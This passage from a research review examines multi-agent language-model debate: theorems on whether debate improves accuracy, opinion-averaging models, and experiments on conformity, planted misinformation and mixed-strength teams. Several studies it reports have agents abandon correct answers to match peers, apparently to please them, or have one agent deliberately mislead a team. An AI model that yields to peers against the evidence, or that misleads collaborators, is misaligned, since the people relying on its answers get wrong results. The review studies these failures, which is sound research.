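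In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate more first answers than the debate needs and keep the set with the most distinct ones, so that the right answer is more likely to be among them. They prove that this raises the chance of success, though the debate that follows is still a martingale. The proof assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely. That is plausible on a hard question where the right answer is rare, but on an easy one, keeping one copy of each answer discards the evidence that most agents agreed on the right one. The method also lets agents weight one another by confidence, which can make the debate drift toward the right answer if the confidence is well calibrated.

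*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) keeps the counting rule but adds a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read. If the critique puts more belief on the right answer than the agent had before, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises. The paper proposes training agents to produce such critiques. Debate then depends on how well agents judge arguments, a skill the original model leaves out.

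### Theorems in which reasons matter

Another line of theory models how agents interpret the responses they read. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) assume that every response comes from a "latent concept", an interpretation of the question or an idea about how to solve it. An agent reads the responses, infers which concept probably produced them, and answers based on that concept. For each response, the agent multiplies its odds on a concept by how many times more likely the response is under that concept than under the alternatives.

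If each of ten responses fits concept A twice as well as concept B, multiplying these ratios favours A by 1,024 to 1, even if all ten responses repeat the same mistake. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine an agent's next answer, regardless of the other responses or even the question. They also prove that in a large group of identical models, the most likely concept almost never changes from one round to the next.

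They define a misconception as a wrong concept that, to the model, explains more than half of the questions of some kind better than the true concept does. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, so adding agents with similar training data is unlikely to help.

Estornell and Liu propose three remedies. Diversity pruning passes on only the responses that differ most from one another, and quality pruning passes on those closest in meaning to the question. Misconception refutation has a model look for errors in the responses and argue against those errors. They prove that diversity pruning makes a shared misconception less likely to prevail when at least half the agents hold it, and that quality pruning makes the correct answer more likely. They also report better results on four benchmarks.

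These methods give little protection against a single agent that confidently hallucinates. Diversity pruning tends to keep an answer that no other agent gives, whether it is true or false. A fluent false answer can also stay close enough to the question to pass a relevance filter.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula but concludes that accuracy rises in every round and that the debate ends up more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The proof assumes that the true concept leads to correct answers more often than any other, that it best explains the question, that no agent rules it out in advance, and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. It also assumes a "seed", at least one first response that fits the true concept better than any other concept.

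The proof does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that adding a response that favours the true concept helps, but other responses may favour a wrong concept more strongly. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on the true concept. The seed doubles those odds, and two mistaken responses each divide them by three. The odds are now 2 to 9, so the agent's belief in the true concept has fallen from 50% to 18%.

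The proof's comparison with voting also leaves out the main advantage of voting, which is that a majority can be more accurate than its average member. The proof treats the accuracy of the first vote as roughly the agents' average accuracy, plus a small error that becomes negligible in large groups. But when independent agents are each right two thirds of the time, the vote is 7 points more accurate than the average agent in a group of three, and its lead approaches 33 points as the group grows.

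The experiments favoured debate more than most. Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model judge answers and statements, for example by choosing the better of two replies. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, did better with debate on all six benchmarks, by up to 4.1 points. The largest difference, however, favoured the vote. When judging statements about sports, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% after debate and 81.8% with a vote. The debates could last ten rounds, so they used far more computation than the vote.

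By the second round, most groups on one benchmark were unanimously right or unanimously wrong. Multiplying odds explains this better than adding counts, which would leave beliefs in between. Hu and colleagues also tried diversity pruning, but it lowered accuracy in 12 of the 22 combinations and raised it in 10. They suspect that pruning has too few distinct answers to choose from when a question has only two or three possible answers.

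### How hard a right answer pulls

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, regard the theorems of Choi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues as compatible. They say debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when the group contains a correct seed. But a correct answer somewhere in the group is not enough to make debate corrective. In the three-agent example, at least one agent is right 96% of the time, yet debate leaves the expected belief at 2/3.

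The results differ because they assume different things about how strongly a right answer influences its readers. In the counting model, right and wrong answers each add one to a weight, whereas Hu's seed is a response whose content makes the truth more credible. A small change to the three-agent example, again with starting weights of 2 and 1, shows how much this assumption matters. The vote before the exchange is right with probability 0.741 in every row.

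| Weight added by a right answer | Weight added by a wrong answer | Expected belief after one round | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.592 | 0.619 |

One round of debate makes the vote much more accurate if right answers are twice as persuasive as wrong ones, and much less accurate if wrong answers are twice as persuasive. To match the accuracy of the first vote, a right answer has to count for about 15% more than a wrong one, because the agents' answers are no longer independent after debate.

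A general result about learning from evidence helps explain the neutral case. A rational agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed that belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this as a test of rationality, and treats predictable changes as a sign that a model is entrenching what it already believes. But someone who knows the truth can expect the agent to improve. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that when evidence comes from the true state of the world, the expected belief in that state never falls. Suppose an agent gives two answers equal odds and then consults a source that is right two thirds of the time. Its belief in the truth rises to 2/3 when the source is right and falls to 1/3 when the source is wrong, so the average is 5/9, up from 1/2.

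Identical agents that count answers do not get this benefit, because each answer they read comes from the same belief they already hold, yet they treat it as new evidence. A right answer can influence an agent more than a wrong one if it includes something the agent lacked, such as a fact or a step it can check.

Liu and colleagues try to give better answers more weight without knowing the truth. Each agent privately predicts what the others believe, and agents that predict well gain influence. They assume that an agent who knows the right answer to a trick question also knows which wrong answer will tempt the others, while the others expect everyone to agree with them. Under that assumption, they prove that the group's expected belief in the truth rises each round. They also report a 20.31% improvement over ordinary debate on their hard questions.

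However, an agent that privately believes something false may also know that it is in the minority. Suppose four of five agents are certain of the right answer and expect everyone to agree, while the fifth is certain of a wrong answer and expects everyone else to reject it. Under the scoring rule, the fifth agent gets a perfect 1 and the others get 0.875, so the one agent that is wrong gains influence.

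## Whether debating agents settle, and what their agreement is worth

Agents that only count one another's answers settle on a belief that varies from run to run, and they can still give different answers. Older theories of how people influence each other give conditions under which everyone ends up with the same opinion, and some also predict which opinion that will be.

### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim. In every round, the agent replaces that number with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change, as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*. If w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to one, the rule is

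x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give two conditions that together guarantee consensus. Every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through other agents, and at least one agent must give some weight to its own opinion. Without the second condition, two agents that copied each other would swap opinions forever. When both conditions hold, all opinions converge to a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which the agents with the most direct and indirect influence count most.

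That average can be wrong. According to doc.surf's *DeGroot learning*, Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group's consensus approaches the truth exactly when the most influential agent's share of the influence shrinks to zero as the group grows. The theorem assumes that starting opinions vary independently around the truth, which is a poor description of copies of one language model.

One agent that never changes its belief can determine what a small group agrees on. Suppose a claim is true, two agents give it a probability of 0.9, and a third gives it 0. If all three average equally, they agree on 0.6 after one round and stay there. If the third agent stays at 0 while the other two keep averaging all three beliefs, those two fall to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.27. Each round leaves them with two thirds of their previous belief, so they tend to 0, and the group converges on rejecting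 a true claim that two of its three members initially thought very likely. An agent that confidently hallucinated and ignored every reply would have this effect on agents that followed DeGroot's rule.

The sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that each agent stays anchored to its first opinion. In the version that Pokharel and Dantu (2026) use in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, the new opinion is

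λ × (the DeGroot average) + (1 − λ) × (the agent's first opinion),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures openness to influence. With λ = 0.5, the two agents in the example fall to 0.75, then to 0.70, and settle at 0.675. They never agree with the third agent, but they still think the claim is probably true. The anchor also protects errors. If the two had started at 0.1 and the third had been certain of the truth, they would have risen only to 0.325.

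Under both rules, every opinion stays within the range of the starting opinions, because an average never lies outside the numbers it combines. If the highest starting opinion is 0.9, no agent can reach 0.95, however good the arguments are.

### Agreement among ideal reasoners

Averaging ignores the reasons behind an opinion, whereas Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns people who take full account of them. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) summarizes the theorem as saying that people cannot agree to disagree. In the theorem, two people start with the same prior probabilities, see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the two numbers must be equal.

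*We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by the same two economists, had earlier shown how people could get to that point. One person states a probability, the other updates on it and replies with her own, and they continue in turn. They always reach agreement, but it can take any number of steps, and they may repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last one. Each repetition still carries information, because it rules out some evidence that would have made the speaker change her probability.

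Their agreement may still leave evidence unused. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of one half, whether they see heads or tails. They agree at once and learn nothing, although they could answer the question by combining what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If each coin landed heads 60% of the time, someone who saw heads would say 0.6 and someone who saw tails would say 0.4, so the first number stated would reveal which side that person saw.

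Language models in a debate are far from meeting these conditions. Copies of one model have no private evidence to exchange. When a model hallucinates, the probability it states is not based on evidence, so a reader that updates on it using Bayes' rule will be misled.

### Language models tested against the averaging rules

Yazici and colleagues put 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network and had them discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral on the topic and was told to give its own view a weight of 80% or 60%. A separate model scored every message on a scale from against to for.

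The agents usually reached consensus. The final standard deviation of their opinions, which were on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.083, or 0.165 when the instructions left out the numerical weights. The speed of convergence also fitted the theory, in which disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds. Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which is smaller in better-connected networks. If λ₂ is 0.9, disagreement halves about every 6.6 rounds.

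But DeGroot's rule correctly predicted the agents' final stance, out of three options, only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted in its favour. The model's own leanings mattered more than the opinions the researchers had assigned.

Pokharel and Dantu found that agents' opinions can also move outside the range of their starting views. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. For five rounds, each copy read one neighbour's answer and restated its probabilities. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the starting range in 77% of runs, compared with about a quarter of runs with the two other models. In one Llama run, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

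Their explanation is a hidden anchor, a belief that keeps pulling on an agent and may differ from every opinion anyone has stated. In the Llama runs, a rule with such an anchor predicted 44% of the variation in new debates, against about 5% for the averaging rules. The anchor rule did no better than the averaging rules for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b, so the evidence for hidden anchors comes from one model. The anchors also don't necessarily pull agents towards the truth. Llama's opinions moved most, but its groups were right least often, in 43% of runs against 57% for the others.

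In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single exchanges in eight small models. Each model saw a conversation in which it had apparently already given a probability, then read a peer's probability and gave a new one. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the new probabilities lay outside the range of the two old ones. Some of that movement would have happened without a peer, since models' answers drift when they are asked again. But when the two old probabilities were clearly different, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's, which cannot happen if the model is taking a weighted average of the two.

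Small drifts add up over many exchanges. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents, and the agents came to believe false claims with four of the eight models. Real groups of twelve agents behaved similarly. After eight rounds, copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave false claims an average probability of 0.73, while copies of Llama 3.1 8B gave them 0.14. Changing the model moved this figure by up to 0.82, compared with at most 0.11 for changing the network. This is compatible with the results of Yazici's team, in which the network determined how fast agents agreed but not what they agreed on.

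The simulation results also differ from the example of the agent that never moves. When 10% of the population stayed fixed at 0.95 on every claim, the population's average opinion shifted by at most 0.15 after 30 rounds. If the other agents had averaged equally with one random agent per round, they would have closed almost four fifths of the gap to 0.95. Instead, the fixed agents mostly prevented consensus. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of populations that agreed fell from 91% to 17%.

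A model's own beliefs can also correct a group's wrong starting answers. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, asked groups of much larger models what percentage of the Earth's surface is water (about 71). Groups of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.7-max ended near 71 whether their starting answers were around 15 or around 90. They did so because each model could already answer correctly, so asking one copy would have been enough. Groups of DeepSeek-v4-pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash followed DeGroot's rule more closely and stayed near their wrong starting answers.

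### Debate compared with reflection

These experiments show that agents often agree after debating, but they might also come to agree if each kept thinking alone. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three copies of a small model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. In the debate condition, the copies followed the usual peer-debate procedure, while in the reflection condition they received the same messages without the others' responses. Both groups had the same number of chances to reconsider, so any difference between them comes from reading other agents' responses.

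The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and 1,700 of them had a reference answer. Every question had three-round debates, and 600 also had twelve-round debates. The table gives the main results. The accuracy and wrong-unanimity figures exclude numerical questions and those for which a program could not read every agent's answer.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
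| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity after three rounds, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Initially split groups that were unanimous at round 12, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same, reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Changed answers already fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
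| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

The gain in accuracy is small, and for Llama it is within the margin of error. The vote also used much less computation.

With every model, groups were more often unanimously wrong after debate than after reflection. For Llama, this happened on 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate. Some reference answers are moral or safety judgements that a reader could dispute, but the increase is just as clear on knowledge questions, where Llama's figure rose from 11.0% to 22.9%. By round twelve, groups that had started split were unanimously wrong on 40% to 57% of questions with debate, compared with 9% to 21% with reflection. These last figures come from only about 45 groups per model and have margins of error of around 15 points.

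Accuracy and wrong unanimity can rise together because a group can become more unanimous without changing its answer. If a lone correct agent gives in to two wrong ones, the majority answer is still wrong, but the split that signalled doubt is gone. When the first majority was wrong, 76% of the Qwen and Llama groups that debated ended up unanimous on that wrong answer. With reflection, 54% of Qwen's groups and 43% of Llama's did.

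In 70% to 90% of groups, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity within three rounds settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. For Qwen and Gemma, the majority prevailed about equally often whether the group ended up right or wrong, so its success is weak evidence of how good its arguments were.

### How many independent voters remain

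Batra and colleagues put a number on what this agreement is worth, using the formula for effective independent voters that Kohli applied to panels of different models. For three agents it is

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness.

On questions where the three agents initially disagreed, their answers after twelve rounds of debate carried as much evidence as those of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. These figures correspond to correlations between the agents of about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. The second and third debaters therefore add almost no evidence that the first is right.

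A low number of effective voters means only that the agents' agreement should not be treated as several separate confirmations. The shared answer can still be good. Three experts who pooled everything they knew and all adopted the best answer would also count as one voter. To get separate confirmations, a system has to keep the answers the agents gave before they could influence one another.

The team also tested when agents choose their answers, by making them answer after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning. When debate changed an agent's answer, this early answer already matched the new one in 48% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% for reflection. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made.

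Agents may still respond to arguments. When the researchers removed either the reasoning or the final answer from peers' messages, the reasoning alone influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answer alone. However, a worked solution usually makes its answer obvious even without the last line, so the test cannot fully separate persuasion from copying. All three models also gave the same text much more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier response, and a peer's stated track record affected how much influence that peer had.

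### Why some agents conform and others do not

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* counts both the mistakes and the corrections that agents make when they change an answer to match a peer's. Its five GPT-4o agents often changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, so the researchers looked separately at the answers that had stayed the same. Of these, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw which options the others had chosen. There were 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 switches from one wrong answer to another.

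Right answers had some advantage. With equal peer support and full reasoning visible, agents that were wrong adopted an available correct answer 40% of the time, while agents that were right switched to a wrong one 32% of the time. But about half of the stable agents that were wrong had no correct peer to learn from. The number of correct peers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers constructed the answers of four peers, agents were right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three.

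Compared with having each agent reconsider alone, letting agents read each other's reasoning made 107 of the group's majority answers right and 107 wrong, so accuracy was 77.35% either way. The researchers then gave an instruction to think independently to the agents most likely to follow a peer. This suppressed both good and bad changes and did not measurably improve accuracy.

Other agents rarely change their answers. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, recent models nearly always kept their first option. When Qian secretly instructed one agent in a pair to argue against the other, the second agent changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

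Batra's and Qian's results differ partly because Batra's near-total consensus concerns only questions on which the group was split, while Qian's figure covers all questions. A two-to-one split becomes unanimous when just one agent changes its answer. If one question in five starts with such a split and every split ends in unanimity for the majority, 93% of all answers stay the same, which is close to what Qian observed. But this cannot explain why agents kept their answers when a partner was instructed to oppose them. A pair has no majority to join, which may be part of the reason, although Qian's groups of three changed their answers no more often.

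Qian suggests that the agents had nothing new to tell one another because they shared the same prompt and much of the same knowledge. On an opinion question, a model may already have considered the opposing case, but on a factual or mathematical question, a peer's solution can contain a step that the agent missed or a plausible mistake that it fails to notice. Agents would therefore be more likely to change their answers on factual and mathematical questions, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one.

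The choice of model matters at least as much. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers to disputed exam questions when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the request also matters. On another exam, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

The same model can yield in one setting and resist in another. Yang measured how far a model's opinion moved when it saw one neighbour's number. DeepSeek moved most and Claude least, with GPT-5.5 just above Claude. But in written discussions among six agents, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 converged, ending 3 to 5 points apart on average on a 100-point scale, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen stayed 59 to 76 points apart. A test of how easily one agent sways another may therefore be a poor guide to what a group will do.

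Conformity does most harm when the majority is wrong, and strong models can sometimes resist it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. When an agent started a discussion as part of a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one team. Such reversals were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with final accuracy of all the changes the researchers tracked.

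Groups improved on these puzzles from 17% to 69% correct with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. The puzzles suit debate because an agent can check a proposed role against every statement, so a lone dissenter can point to a contradiction. But Wu and colleagues had no reflection control. Their agents also worked through each puzzle again one character at a time, and some of the improvement may have come from that extra work.

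## One misinformed or weaker agent in a group

In most of the debates described so far, the agents were copies of one model with the same information, and nobody knew in advance which would be wrong. Researchers measure the harm one mistaken agent does by either planting a false belief in one agent or putting a weaker model among stronger ones.

### A false passage for some of the agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, planted false beliefs in agents that had no intention to deceive. For each of 1,142 questions, a language model wrote a short false statement meant to lead a reader to a wrong answer. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the statement says that cultural ties between Vietnam and the country with code 856 lead travellers to confuse dialling codes.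 The questions came from three benchmarks: Complex Web Questions, which asks for facts that take several steps to find; WinoGrande, which asks which of two options fills a blank; and ETHICS, which asks whether most people would consider an action ethical.

Three copies of a model debated each question. Between zero and three of them had the false passage in their role description, with no hint that it might be wrong. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each either agreed with the current draft answer or objected and proposed a better one. They voted after three turns and took up to two more if the vote was tied. The control was a vote among three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of answers written after reading the passage.

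The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as supporting a wrong answer. These were more misleading than the full set of passages. On ETHICS, they lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 points for the full set. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 114 ETHICS questions.

| Misinformed agents | Llama 3.3 70B, debate | Llama, vote | GLM-4.7-Flash, debate | GLM, vote | GPT-OSS-120B, debate | GPT-OSS, vote |
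|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 85.1 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 52.6 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

One misinformed agent lowered the vote's score by only 2 to 4 points, because the other two agents outvoted it. It lowered the debate's score by 10 to 16 points, leaving debate 7 to 12 points behind the vote. On WinoGrande, debate trailed by 2 to 8 points, and on Complex Web Questions it ranged from 4 points behind to 1 point ahead. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote on any model or task.

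With two misinformed agents, the result usually reverses and debate beats voting. Without debate, the two outvote the third agent, but in a debate the third can still change their minds. Across the three tasks, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points when two or three agents were misinformed. The clear exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate still scored 7 points below the vote. The counting model of Choi and colleagues predicts a similar pattern, with a loss from debate when the majority starts out right and a gain when it starts out wrong.

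Debate usually beat the vote even when all three agents were misinformed. Adding more voters would not have matched debate on ETHICS, where a vote among 15 misinformed answers was right only 15% to 33% of the time, compared with 43% to 44% for debate. But Becker and colleagues did not test agents that reconsider alone, which might have recovered as much accuracy. The control also placed the passage directly after the question instead of in a role description, which may have given it more weight. Debate recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and fully misinformed groups still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read the passage.

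### How the false answer spreads

The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. For debates in which it gave the wrong answer in the first turn, Becker and colleagues counted how often the other agents disagreed with it and then adopted its answer. In GPT-OSS's ETHICS debates, an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed agent 76% of the time and switched to its answer in 20% of those cases. It disagreed with the other uninformed agent only 7% of the time, but switched in 50% of those cases. The misinformed agent therefore changed a given agent's answer to its own about 15% of the time (0.76 × 0.20), compared with about 3.5% for the other uninformed agent (0.07 × 0.50), because it disagreed far more often.

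The other models and tasks gave similar results. After the first turn, agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 10% to 32% of disagreements and an uninformed colleague's in 26% to 71%. One turn later, the difference was within the margin of error. An uninformed agent that dissents usually has the right answer, which the other agents may already have found plausible, so the earlier difference doesn't show that agents can recognise a planted falsehood.

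True information spread more easily than false information on WinoGrande. Giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while misinforming one agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. On Complex Web Questions the advantage was smaller, and GLM showed none. Uninformed agents rarely corrected a misinformed one. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

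### Speaking first and speaking last

The misinformed agent had more influence when it spoke later. Listeners who disagreed with it adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first, 8% to 33% when it spoke second and 24% to 62% when it spoke last. Speaking last matters even more if the group takes the last speaker's answer instead of voting. Under that rule, the ETHICS debates with one misinformed agent scored 15 to 20 points lower than the independent vote.

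In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found an advantage for the first speaker instead. They combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models and four benchmarks. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and then voted. On questions where the two models disagreed when asked alone, the group ended up with the strong model's answer rather than the weak one's 79.8% of the time when the strong model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

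These findings are compatible because the studies measure influence differently. Becker and colleagues count only listeners that still disagree at the end of the first turn. If the misinformed agent speaks first, this count excludes the listeners it convinced immediately and includes only those that read its answer and rejected it. If it speaks last, the others have not yet had a chance to respond. Xu and colleagues compare the final result with the answers that the models gave alone, so their measure includes agents that the first speaker convinced immediately. In the standard peer-debate protocol, all agents answer before reading each other's answers, so no agent has the first speaker's advantage.

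Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the strong model's influence when it spoke last. Telling it to be disagreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while telling it to be agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1. Being disagreeable helped because the strong model was more accurate on its own (62.3%, compared with 41.3% for the weak model). When the weak agents were told to be disagreeable instead, accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

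### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be wrong and telling the agent to check it against its own knowledge. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points. With one misinformed agent, it raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande, but on ETHICS it helped only GPT-OSS. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest drop in accuracy.

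A separate verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. With Llama and GLM, it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 to 8 points. Becker and colleagues note that the verifier reported only after the agents had stated their solutions, and conclude that any remedy has to be part of the discussion.

The warning works by directing the agents' attention to a specific piece of outside text. A hallucinated fact is not marked in this way. It comes from the model's own knowledge, which agents given the warning are told to rely on.

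### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Alone, they scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, respectively. The table compares the percentage accuracy of a vote on each mixed group's first answers with that of a vote after two rounds of debate. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

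| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
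| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

The largest loss was 12 points, for one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU. The weak models caused much of this loss, since three Mistrals with no stronger partner lost 9.2 points. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral better shows the effect of a single weaker agent. It lost about 8 points on CommonsenseQA and MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K, roughly twice as much as three Llamas did. Two GPTs lost at most 2.2 points when they debated with a Mistral.

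Debate helped in six of the 21 cases. The largest gains were 5.6 points on MMLU for the group with one of each model and 4.4 points on GSM8K for the group with one GPT and two Llamas. It never helped on CommonsenseQA. The gains on GSM8K fit the idea that a weaker model can easily check a correct calculation.

Some of the comparisons probably depend on how the researchers broke ties. One GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K by voting, although a single Mistral is right only 34% of the time. A correct majority in this group needs at least one correct Mistral, which can happen on at most about 68% of questions, so the remaining correct answers must come from ties that went to GPT. On MMLU, the group with one of each model voted less accurately than one GPT and two Mistrals, although Llama is better than Mistral. If ties explain that too, the 5.6 points that the mixed group gained by debating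 instead of voting are partly due to an unusually weak vote. After the debate, this group was still 19 points less accurate than GPT alone.

Across the groups, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to please one another, so they told each agent to maximise its total payoff, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, which in many cases became more frequent. The prompt probably failed because it gives an agent no new way to tell which answer is right. An agent that treats the others' agreement as evidence may adopt their answer in trying to be correct.

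In Xu and colleagues' experiments, mixed groups were 4 to 6 points more accurate than the strong model alone. They used generally newer models and harder questions, and their weak agents could apparently contribute something useful. Some of the gain may also come from the extra attempts in a four-round debate, because the baseline was a single answer from the strong model. When they made the strong agent disagreeable and the weak agents agreeable, the strong agent had more influence than when only the strong agent was given an instruction, but accuracy was slightly lower.

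### Teams that know who the expert is

A group could protect itself from weaker members by deferring to its best one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents do this. Teams of four small models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent had the official experts' reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking error was 79% higher than that agent's own error on the Moon task and 56% higher on the yacht task. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, as the team's error was still 82% higher on the Moon task and 59% higher on the yacht task.

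The transcripts suggest that the other agents treated the expert's view as one opinion to balance against their own. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits regulate temperature and the crew would land on the sunlit side. Another agent acknowledged the argument but then proposed a compromise position for the heater. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose members deferred more did better. These are only correlations, but the gap also grew as the researchers enlarged the teams from two to eight agents. Teams did only slightly worse when one member deliberately tried to mislead them, perhaps because compromise also reduces the influence of bad advice.

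Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included frontier models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever any member has it. Teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on the mathematics test MATH-500. They beat a majority vote on all five, by 2 to 14 points. Discussion apparently allowed these teams to use some of the better models' knowledge, while a vote gave every member equal weight.

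When the researchers told the teams which member had the most expertise on each question, the teams overtook the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. A real system would not have this hint, because it would not know which models do best on the question.

### Planted errors and hallucinations

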